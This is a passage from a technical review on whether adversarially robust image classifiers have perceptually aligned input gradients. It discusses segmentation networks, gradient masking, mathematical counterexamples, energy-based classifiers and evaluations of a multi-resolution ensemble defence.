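A network could also learn to avoid the grid pattern. With weights of ½, 1 and ½ in the one-dimensional example, every position receives a gradient of 1. Nothing in ordinary training particularly pushes the network toward these weights, but a penalty on the gradient's size might. Measuring the grid pattern before and after adversarial training would show whether the network learns to avoid it.

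Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, divides the gradient evenly among them. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) predicted that average pooling would make networks more robust than strides or max-pooling would (max-pooling keeps only the largest value). Tests with 20 networks per architecture confirmed this, but after training, the gradients of the average-pooling networks were about ten times as large as predicted. The experiment measured gradient size and robustness, so it does not show whether the gradients also became more recognisable.

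### Segmentation networks

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as car, to every pixel. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) tested four such networks with 21 classes, including background. Two were trained on images attacked with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. In another, only the backbone, which extracts features, was robust. It came from an ImageNet classifier trained with an L2 budget of 3. Mean overlap in the table is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

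| Network | Clean pixel accuracy | Clean mean overlap | Attacked pixel accuracy | Attacked mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 91.4% | 60.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Robust backbone, ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 19.0% | 68.4% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial, ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 32.2% | 80.4% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, ResNet-101 | 82.0% | 6.8% | 74.5% | 4.5% |

To test the gradients, Sandoval-Segura filled a square of 100 by 100 pixels with the image's average colour, then used PGD to alter the image to make the network's output match the correct labels. The loss discouraged changes outside the square. The standard network filled the square with fine, meaningless patterns, while the adversarially trained networks usually produced plausible colours and shapes, such as an aircraft's rudder. The results depended on where the square was placed. The ResNet-50 restored a car's right headlight but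 not its left one, and neither adversarially trained network could restore a face.

A harder test started from a uniform colour and changed the whole image, so the search had no texture to build on. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced windows and wheels in the regions labelled "car", and legs in the region labelled "person". These results extend the generative effect to another task, but the evidence is a small number of images that Sandoval-Segura judged by eye.

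The robustness figures also need careful interpretation. If the background covers 74.5% of the pixels, a network that labelled everything as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74.5% and a mean overlap of 3.5%, close to the attacked ResNet-101's results. The evaluation also used the same three-step attack as the training, and *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) shows that earlier ways of testing these networks can overestimate their robustness.

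Sandoval-Segura's images were less realistic than those Santurkar and colleagues made with a classifier. This is surprising if one expects per-pixel labels to teach a network more about objects than a single label per image does. One reason may be short training, since the ResNet-50 had only nine passes through the data and the ResNet-101 three. Another is that a single label may push a network to learn an object's overall shape.

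The robust backbone improved the pictures a little, but they were still not plausible. This does not isolate the backbone's effect, because that network also had a different training norm and its final training used another data set. *Robust Semantic Segmentation* also starts from robust backbones, but continues with robust training on the segmentation task and gets robust networks with a manageable amount of computation. Testing the gradients of those networks would give better evidence than Sandoval-Segura's unfinished training runs.

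### Comparing data sets

Researchers have found aligned gradients on data sets from small digits to full-size photographs, but with different methods and tests.

| Data set | Classes | Image size | Training method | Evidence of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28 | Adversarial (Tsipras and colleagues); gradient penalty (Ross and Doshi-Velez) | Displayed gradients |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 32 × 32 | Gradient penalty (Ross and Doshi-Velez) | Displayed gradients |
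| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | Adversarial, noise, gradient penalty (Srinivas and colleagues) | Similarity to the score |
| Restricted ImageNet | 9 | 224 × 224 | Adversarial (Tsipras and colleagues) | Large-perturbation images |
| ImageNet-64 | 1,000 | 64 × 64 | Adversarial (Srinivas and colleagues) | Similarity to the score |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | Noise with smoothing (Kaur and colleagues) | Large-perturbation images |
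| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | Adversarial, gradient penalty (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Displayed gradients, edge correlation |

This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to easy data sets, but we can't tell from the table where it is strongest, because the networks also differ between data sets. For example, the gradient-penalty results for MNIST and SVHN come from small convolutional networks, while the one for ImageNet comes from a large transformer.

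CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64 are easier to compare because Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s adversarially on both, but ImageNet-64 has images twice as wide and 100 times as many classes, and the score used a different noise level on each. The similarity values are therefore not on a common scale, though their rise and fall can be compared.

The networks that Srinivas and colleagues compared on ImageNet-64 and full ImageNet differed in training strength as well as image size. The difference in training strength may explain why alignment fell only on ImageNet-64, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image size, even though the two data sets contain the same classes.

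The data set may also affect how well training directly for alignment works. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the method of Ganz and colleagues improved robustness on small data sets but helped only slightly on TinyImageNet. Their own edge-matching network became much more robust on full ImageNet, so this kind of gain seems possible on large data sets. However, the two studies differ in architecture and in the gradients they trained for.

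### Number of classes

A large and varied set of classes could make even an aligned gradient less selective, without making the classifier worse. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a data set that mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space. The background then helps to identify the class, so there may be nothing in the image that a good classifier should ignore. Even the ideal classifier's gradient might cover the whole picture and reveal little about which parts matter.

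Because the ideal gradient subtracts the probability-weighted average of the class scores, the effect should depend on which classes are plausible for the image. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so for a picture of a terrier, the most probable alternatives are other breeds, which people photograph in similar places, and the background should largely cancel. In a data set with only two classes, such as horses and zebras, the background may not cancel at all.

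One could test this by grouping the same photographs into fewer, broader classes and retraining the same network with the same budget. Restricted ImageNet groups classes this way, but its published pictures come from networks that differ from the networks used for full ImageNet in more than the labels.

### Image size

A simple calculation shows how image size can affect the size of a gradient. Take one linear unit with $d$ inputs and random weights of variance $1/d$, a common choice that keeps the output at the same scale for any $d$. Each weight has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the L1 norm of the gradient is about

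$$d \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{d}.$$

The L1 norm of the gradient is 44 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 310 for a 224-by-224 one, while the L2 norm stays at about 1. An L-infinity attack with the same budget can therefore change the output seven times as much on the larger image. The calculation assumes an untrained network with uncorrelated weights, so it gives only a rough idea of how a trained network behaves.

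Rescaling for display hides this difference, so larger images are a reason to expect less robustness under a fixed L-infinity budget, but not necessarily worse alignment. A gradient of 32 by 32 pixels has little room to show an eye or a paw, so people may find larger gradients easier to recognise even if the networks are no better aligned. Measures such as LPIPS have a similar problem because they depend on the resolution at which the pictures are compared.

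### More training data

Adversarial training benefits from far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so researchers often add images from a generative model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the benefit by training convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. They modelled the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, as

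$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. The values of $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. More data, better data and larger networks all improved robustness. The best network trained on 500 million samples and reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The model predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

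To understand this limit, three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. The reported averages imply that the people classified about 64% of them correctly. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues considered 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few of the four raters could identify the original class. For 39% of these (about 280), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

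Those 280 images are relevant to alignment because AutoAttack, which relies largely on gradients, made some pictures look like a different class to people while changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, the same limit used in training. This resembles the generative effect, which usually requires much larger changes. But the images make up less than 3% of the test set, and the raters saw only images that had fooled one network. Without the same test on networks trained on less data, the result cannot show that more data improved alignment.

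Salvatore and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks from different groups and found that the more robust ones tended to produce more recognisable images. The networks differed in several ways besides training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data either.

Theory gives no single prediction about how more training data affects gradient alignment. If more data brings a network closer to the ideal classifier, its gradients should become more like the ideal classifier's, which show how the plausible classes differ. But Walker and colleagues expect gradients to resemble the input image less as training data become denser. Both could happen, since they concern different kinds of alignment. With more data, a gradient could become better at turning a photograph of a dog into one of a cat, yet look less like the original photograph.

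The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on different amounts of data would be a good starting point for a controlled test, because they share a basic design and training method. But similarity to the score would be a risky measure. One of the generators used to make their training images, the diffusion model EDM, comes from the same work as the diffusion models that Srinivas and colleagues used to estimate the score. A network trained on EDM's images might match that score because it has learned patterns specific to that generator. Asking people to judge the gradients, or using the score from an unrelated generator, would reduce this problem.

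## Which robust models lack aligned gradients?

Some robust classifiers have input gradients that look like static or are zero almost everywhere, so robustness alone does not guarantee alignment. The clearest counterexamples are mathematical constructions and a defence that rounds every pixel to black or white. Excessively robust networks, which also lose much of their accuracy, seem to be the only published cases where adversarial training made a network robust but its loss gradients on ordinary images still look like a standard model's.

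Ganz and colleagues state without qualification that robust classifiers have aligned gradients and non-robust ones do not, so a single counterexample refutes their claim. Kaur and colleagues suggest only that alignment may be a general property of robust classifiers, which is compatible with unusual exceptions.

### Adding the same function to every class score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that one can change a network's class gradients at will without changing any prediction. Take a classifier with logits $z_i(x)$, choose any function $g(x)$, and add it to every logit:

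$$\tilde z_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla_x \tilde z_i = \nabla_x z_i + \nabla_x g.$$

Adding $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. Every probability therefore stays the same at every image, including attacked ones. Robust accuracy under any threat model and any guarantee from randomized smoothing also stay the same.

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs has the logits $z_1 = w \cdot x$ and $z_2 = -w \cdot x$, where $w$ looks like a cat. Let $a$ be a pattern of static, and add $g(x) = (a - w) \cdot x$ to both logits. The gradient for "cat" is now $a$, which is pure static, and the gradient for "dog" is $a - 2w$. But if the correct class is "cat", the loss gradient is

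$$p_2(\nabla_x \tilde z_2 - \nabla_x \tilde z_1) = p_2\big((a - 2w) - a\big) = -2p_2 w,$$

exactly as before. A suitable $g$ can turn any one class gradient into any picture. The remaining class gradients then follow, because the differences between them cannot change. If $a$ is much larger than $w$, the static swamps both.

This rules out any proof that robustness implies aligned class gradients, since robustness depends only on the predictions. It also affects large-perturbation images made by raising a logit, as Kaur and colleagues did. Santurkar and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss instead, so their images would stay the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) corrects an image generator's output with the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier's log-probability, which the construction also leaves unchanged.

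*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such an alteration to an image classifier. The alteration strongly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities. It would also work on a robust network, because it does not depend on how the network was trained.

Ordinary training neither encourages nor discourages noise in the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that increased the curvature of the logits. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.9%, and the class gradients became noisier. When they followed these gradients from random inputs, a separate classifier recognised the intended class in only 16.4% of the results, compared with 59.5% for the ordinary network. This shows that class gradients can get much worse with only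 a small loss of accuracy. However, they did not attack the network, so it is not an example of a robust model that lacks aligned gradients.

Tests of a network can easily avoid this problem by subtracting the average class gradient from each class gradient, or by using the gradient of the log-probability. Both methods remove $\nabla_x g$, so the construction refutes the general claim only for raw class gradients.

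### A ripple in the loss

Loss gradients are not safe from manipulation either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a sine wave with a tiny height and a very high frequency to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. One cannot add the same wave to the loss for every class, because the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. But a small change to their example avoids this difficulty. With two classes, add the wave to one logit:

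$$\tilde z_1(x) = z_1(x) + \eta \sin(m\, a \cdot x),$$

where $a$ is a pattern of static with length 1. The loss changes by at most $\eta$, and a prediction can change only where the two logits were within $\eta$ of each other. The gradient of $z_1 - z_2$, however, gains a term of length up to $\eta m$ in the direction of $a$. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $m = 100{,}000$, that length is 100. A robust classifier would keep almost all its robustness, and its loss gradient would look like static.

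*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* repeats the argument that training a classifier to be more robust off the manifold than on it makes its gradients lie approximately along the manifold. This is true if robustness means a weak response to tiny random noise, because being more robust off the manifold is then the same property as having gradients approximately along it. The conclusion does not follow if robustness means that predictions survive attacks of a given size, because the pattern $a$ can point off the manifold without changing those predictions.

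The ripple is artificial, and a little averaging removes it. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the wave by $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is $e^{-50}$ for $\sigma = 0.0001$. More realistically, the loss gradient is close to zero when a network is very confident, so small irregularities left over from training could dominate the gradient.

### A robust linear classifier

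A linear classifier that outputs the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ has the gradient $w$ at every image. The loss gradient can vary in length and sign, but it is always a multiple of $w$. Walker and colleagues prove that the smallest L2 change that reaches the decision boundary is also a multiple of $w$. The gradient can therefore show a template for the class, but it cannot match the position of an object that appears in a different place in each image. This holds however the classifier became robust. Tsipras and colleagues, for instance, also obtained a robust linear classifier for MNIST without any attacks, by training only on pixels well correlated with the label.

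Even the best possible robustness does not prevent this. For example, suppose one half of each image is blank, encoded as 0, and the other half contains a pattern $v$ for class +1 or $-v$ for class −1. The pattern can appear in either half. The linear classifier with $w = (v, v)$ and $b = 0$ labels all four possible images correctly, and each is $\|v\|/\sqrt{2}$ from the boundary. No classifier can keep all four images farther from its boundary, because $(v, 0)$ and $(0, -v)$ belong to different classes and are only $\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|$ apart. Yet the gradient at $(v, 0)$ shows the pattern in the blank half too.

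A single gradient of this classifier does not pick out the object, but the classifier passes the generative test because subtracting $w$ from $(v, 0)$ gives $(0, -v)$, a perfect image of the other class. The example shows that a robust model's gradients, even its loss gradients, need not locate the object. Deep networks do not have this limit, and the robust ones that Shah and colleagues tested on BlockMNIST had gradients that highlighted only the digit.

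### Gradient masking on MNIST

Gradient masking makes a network look more robust than it is because the network's gradients mislead attacks that rely on them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found it in an L-infinity network for MNIST. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images under the strongest of several attacks of each kind. The attacks include decision-based ones, which use only the predicted labels, not gradients.

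| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| Worst of all three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

The L-infinity network resisted L1 and L2 attacks that follow the gradient, but decision-based attacks broke it. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the first layer, which had learned filters of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x - 0.3))$. The output and derivative of such a filter are both zero for pixel values up to 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, and an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot make them bright enough to activate the filter. An L2 attack with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, but the gradient doesn't indicate which four to choose.

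Masking of this kind could even make a gradient look more like the digit, because if the filters block the gradient at every black pixel, what remains lies on the digit's strokes. This may explain some of the clarity of the MNIST gradients that Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018, since they also trained an L-infinity network with a budget of 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh displayed no gradients, so nobody has made the comparison. The L2 network would be a useful control because its robustness to L2 attacks appears to be genuine.

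If masking limited the gradient entirely to the strokes, the gradient could only fade or strengthen them. It would leave out added ink in black areas, which can turn one digit into another. The masking in a real network may be only partial. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that learning such filters often coincides with weakness to gradient-free attacks, but finds no consistent relation between the number of filters and masking.

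Training against more kinds of attack did not prevent gradient masking. The network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on the worst attack across three norms also masked its gradients, and it classified only 52.4% of images correctly when the attacker could choose any of the three.

These results show that an aligned gradient can be misleading outside the training norm, but they do not include an example of a robust network without aligned gradients. A better candidate may be the network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it classified 82.5% of images correctly under those changes and 0.0% under L-infinity attacks of up to 4/255. It resists rotations and shifts but is as fragile as a standard network to small pixel changes, so its gradients would show whether alignment requires resistance to small pixel changes.

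Different kinds of robustness may require different gradients. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in the toy problem with one strong feature and many weak ones, no classifier can have an average error below 50% across an L-infinity attack that reverses the weak features and an L1 attack of size 2. An L-infinity-robust classifier uses the strong feature, while an L1-robust classifier spreads its gradient over all the weak features.

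### Rounding the pixels

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 gives a robust MNIST classifier with no useful gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that this rounding makes a standard network about as robust to L-infinity attacks as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. It works because most MNIST pixels are already almost black or white. With a rounding threshold of 0.5, a change of 0.3 can flip a pixel only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8.

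A small change to a pixel does not change the rounded image unless the pixel is exactly at the threshold. The class gradients and the loss gradient are therefore zero for almost every image, and displaying them gives a blank picture. This makes a working classifier, not just a mathematical construction, a counterexample to the unqualified claim that robust models have aligned gradients. The defence does mask gradients, but its robustness to L-infinity attacks is real.

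Smoothing the classifier makes its gradient nonzero but need not align it. If the network after the rounding step is linear with weights $w$, smoothing with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ gives a gradient of about $0.22\,w_i$ at every black or white pixel. This is the standard network's gradient scaled by about 0.22, so any noise in $w$ remains.

The counterexample depends on MNIST's nearly black-and-white images. Photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so rounding would discard much more information, and many pixels would be near the threshold.

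### Certified and purification-based defences

Randomized smoothing is one way to certify robustness, and Kaur and colleagues found aligned gradients in smoothed models. Another is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of values for each pixel through the network. For a first layer with weight matrix $W$, the output ranges are centred on $Wx$, and each extends on either side by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights in the corresponding row of $W$. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that IBP gives lower bounds on the differences between the correct class's logit and the others. Training tries to make these bounds positive.

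For a linear classifier and an image of class +1, the lower bound that interval bound propagation (IBP) gives on the score is $w \cdot x + b - \epsilon\|w\|_1$. Training on this bound penalises the same L1 norm as L-infinity adversarial training, so the two methods might produce similar gradients. But in a deep network, IBP's bounds can be much too wide. Suppose two hidden units both compute $x_1 + x_2$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is always zero, but IBP gives each hidden unit a range of $\pm 2\epsilon$ and the output a range of $\pm 4\epsilon$. IBP training therefore penalises weights that have no effect on the gradient, which could limit what the network learns. No study seems to have displayed the gradients of IBP-trained networks, so it is unknown whether they are aligned.

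*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) certifies the saliency map rather than the classifier, so it does not show which robust models lack aligned gradients. It guarantees a minimum overlap between the map's $K$ largest entries before and after an attack on the image. A stable map can still be meaningless to people. For example, a linear classifier with noisy weights has the same gradient everywhere, so its map would have perfect overlap.

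*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) changes images to activate a single neuron. This gave recognisable textures for networks trained with adversarial training or either of the paper's own two methods, but not for networks trained with IG-Norm, which encourages stable attribution maps. The IG-Norm result would be a counterexample to the link between robustness and aligned gradients only if those networks were also robust, which can't be judged from the images.

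Purification defences use a generative model to move an attacked image back towards the manifold of realistic images before classifying it. A perfect projection onto a flat manifold would remove noise from the gradient, as a denoiser in front of a standard classifier does, and could produce alignment without robust training. But if purification maps all nearby images to exactly the same output, as rounding does, the gradient is zero. Both results are possible in theory, and the main studies of aligned gradients include no purification defence that would show which one occurs.

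### Confident inputs that people cannot recognise

Salvatore and colleagues found that some adversarially trained networks pass the usual visual tests but produce poor images when the search starts from random noise and continues until a class reaches 90% probability. Their search follows the log-probability, which does not change when the same function is added to every logit, so noise shared by all the class gradients cannot explain the failures.

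They measured how widely the resulting images vary with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th principal direction, then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Images that vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of $k$. The maximum on CIFAR-10 is 3,072.

| Images | Participation ratio | Recognisable to people? |
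|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | Yes |
| Standard network | about 3,060 | No |
| Network with 43.2% robust accuracy | 1,397 to 3,016 | No |
| Network with 60.0%, dog and horse | 307 and 289 | Yes |
| Network with 71.1%, horse, dog and deer | 140, 133 and 80 | Yes |

Salvatore and colleagues interpret the ratio as the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They argue that networks are easy to fool because this set fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. But if the network's output changes continuously, every image with a probability above 90% has a small ball of such images around it. The set is therefore 3,072-dimensional, even for a robust network. The ratio describes the images that the search finds, which depend on where the search starts.

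In the networks with the highest ratios, the search moved only a short distance, so much of the visible noise may be left over from the starting image. That noise could be hiding a faint object produced by following the gradient. Displaying only the difference between the starting and final images would reveal any such object. Leftover noise is a weaker explanation for the most robust networks, where the squared distance reached about 600. Two random noise images are about 512 apart by the same measure, so the search must have replaced most of the original noise, yet most classes still looked like noise.

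The 90% threshold is also high. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of only 60 to 70%, so the search continues past the probabilities typical of real images. Salvatore and colleagues also excluded some of the most likely counterexamples, networks that mask their gradients, because sampling from them would take much more computation.

On ImageNet, the more robust networks produced recognisable textures and parts of objects. The images that Kaur and colleagues made with randomized smoothing also lacked global coherence. Gradients seem to capture local features more reliably than how a whole object is arranged. This limits the generative effect, but the textures and parts are still related to the class, so these gradients are partly aligned.

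Robust accuracy depends only on the network's predictions inside small balls around the test images, so it does not require good gradients on random noise either. Unrecognisable images made from noise therefore do not refute a claim about gradients on real photographs.

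## Which models show aligned gradients without being robust?

Some models with little robustness produce recognisable images under large perturbations. The best example is an ensemble that examines each image at several resolutions and classifies only about 11% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a strong attack. But no trained network is a perfect example, because each one either keeps some robustness or has a plain gradient that isn't aligned.

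### What counts as not robust

Any attack that stays within its budget gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Low accuracy under even a crude attack is therefore good evidence that a network isn't robust, but high accuracy may only mean that the attack didn't suit the model, especially if the model adds random noise to its input or combines its outputs in unusual ways. The right test is a strong attack adapted to the model, at a stated budget.

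The budget matters because a network can fail at 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, and still resist smaller attacks. One example is the network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 1/255.

### Classifiers that are also generative models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the logits of any classifier can define a density over images and labels:

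$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{z_i(x)}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Nobody can compute it for a deep network, but dividing the first formula by the second cancels it and leaves the usual softmax probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues call a classifier trained this way a joint energy-based model (JEM). The energy of an image-label pair is its negative logit, so low energy means high density.

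Neither $Z$ nor the overall frequency of a class depends on the image, so

$$\nabla_x z_y = \nabla_x \log p(x, y) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y).$$

The gradient of each class's logit is exactly the score of that class under the model's own density, so it resembles the score of real images only if that density fits them. A standard classifier's density may not fit them, because $p(x)$ also depends on any term shared by all the logits, and ordinary training doesn't constrain that term.

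A JEM therefore trains on $\log p(y \mid x)$, the ordinary classification term, plus $\log p(x)$. The second term works as follows:

1. Take an image from a store of earlier samples, or start from random noise 5% of the time.
2. Move it 20 steps along the gradient of $\log p(x)$, with a little noise added at each step.
3. Update the weights to raise the density at real images and lower it at the generated one.
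4. Return the generated image to the store.

If following the gradient leads to static, this training lowers the density the model assigns to it, so the training aims almost directly at realistic gradients. Grathwohl and colleagues note a similarity to adversarial training, which also follows input gradients to find an image and then weakens the network's response to it.

A test of this result started from noise and raised each model's probability for "car" above 90%. A standard network produced unstructured noise, an adversarially trained one produced some structure, and the JEM produced visible parts of cars. The search increased $p(y \mid x)$, so a good model of $p(x)$ alone cannot explain the difference. But the comparison covers only one class and relies on visual judgement.

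The JEM was also considerably more robust than a standard network in attacks on 300 images, though less robust than adversarially trained networks at many budgets. Moving the image a few steps towards higher density before classifying it made the JEM more robust still. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* describes the same steps as a way to refine an arbitrary image.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures for the original JEM: 7.3% under a 20-step PGD attack and 4.3% under AutoAttack, against 0.06% and 0% for a standard network. Two later variants scored 29.6% and 41.1% under AutoAttack. These are L-infinity attacks. The budget was probably 8/255, since the adversarially trained networks in the comparison scored between 50% and 56%, which is common at that budget. Jiang and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the models, so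 the true figures could be lower still.

The original JEM thus has almost no robustness at the larger budget, but Grathwohl and colleagues found some robustness to smaller attacks. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much an attack changed the energy. The average change was 10.2 in the standard network, 5.9 in the JEM and 1.5 in a network trained with PGD, so density training made the logits less sensitive even without attacks during training.

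The paper's method, EB-JDAT, trains on the density of clean images and reduces the energy gap between clean and attacked ones. The table compares robustness with the quality of generated images, measured by FID (lower is better).

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| EB-JDAT | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |
| EB-JDAT without the clean-density term | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
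| Classification of attacked images only | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |

Robust accuracy is evidently a poor guide to image quality here. The JEM and EB-JDAT have almost the same FID, although EB-JDAT's robust accuracy is about 60 percentage points higher. The last network is nearly as robust as EB-JDAT but generates far worse images, though its training collapsed after 41 passes through the data.

FID does not settle whether the gradients behind the decisions are aligned, however. The JEM's sampler follows

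$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

which includes everything the class gradients share. One could attach an excellent model of $\log p(x)$ to a standard classifier by adding the right function to all its logits. It would then generate good images with the same predictions and no extra robustness. The car test is better evidence because it excludes this shared part.

### Classifiers built from diffusion models

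*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) uses a diffusion model to estimate how likely an image is under each class, then converts these likelihoods into class probabilities with Bayes' theorem. If the likelihoods were exact, this would be the ideal classifier, whose gradient is the difference between class scores. Diffusion models usually provide only a bound on the log-likelihood, so the classifier's actual gradient only approximates that difference.

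These classifiers are poor candidates for alignment without robustness, because robustness is the main advantage claimed for them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes them as robust, but notes that the leading models on the public leaderboard RobustBench rely on adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training at that stage. That method does not compute class likelihoods, so there is no particular reason to expect its gradients to match the score.

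Even a perfect model of the data would not guarantee robustness. Take the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues again, with one strong feature $x_1$ and 10,000 weak ones. If the two labels are equally common, the ideal classifier uses

$$\log \frac{p(+1 \mid x)}{p(-1 \mid x)} = 2.94\,x_1 + 0.08 \sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001} x_i.$$

The gradient for every weak feature is 0.08, which exactly equals the difference between the two class scores. Yet the attack described earlier, which changes each feature by 0.08, makes even this classifier almost always wrong. A gradient can therefore match the score without the classifier being robust at this budget. The example contains no object for a person to recognise, so this result applies to the score-based measure of alignment and not to human judgements of it.

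### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. To support this idea, they built a classifier without adversarial training. The classifier receives copies of a CIFAR image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each enlarged to full size and altered with random noise, small shifts and colour changes. Separate linear classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a voting rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate.

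Its images are among the most convincing from any classifier trained on CIFAR. Starting from plain grey, 400 gradient steps towards "apple" produced a recognisable apple. The same procedure gave only suggestive patterns with a leading adversarially trained network and noise with a standard one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan show four images for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, not just for the best classes. When they started from photographs, a pear became two apples and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain.

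These ensembles were also claimed to be highly robust. Combining three of them gave about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 accuracy was about five percentage points higher than that of the best adversarially trained model.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single ensembles with the released code and tested them on 100 images from each data set at the same budget.

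| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks adapted to the model | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The ensemble's randomness and voting rule had masked its gradients, so most of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the standard attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients do not imply robustness. They mention that ME-Net, an earlier defence with interpretable gradients, also had low robustness on CIFAR-10 under adapted attacks.

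The first version of their evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a bug that let perturbations reach 160/255 instead of 8/255. The table gives the corrected results. Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger ensemble that uses all 54 layers of its network.

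Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model, because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience labeled an attacked image of a house as a road and an attacked image of the sea as a mountain, as the model had. This is weak evidence because it involved only two images and a short list of possible answers, though Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases with an adversarially trained network. In Zhang and colleagues' pictures, only some perturbations clearly resemble the target class.

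The ensemble's design helps to explain why its gradients look good. Let $D_r$ shrink an image to $r$ by $r$ pixels, let $U_r$ enlarge it again, and let $g_r$ be the loss gradient with respect to that enlarged copy. Leaving out the colour changes and shifts, the gradient with respect to the original image is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_r D_r^\top U_r^\top g_r.$$

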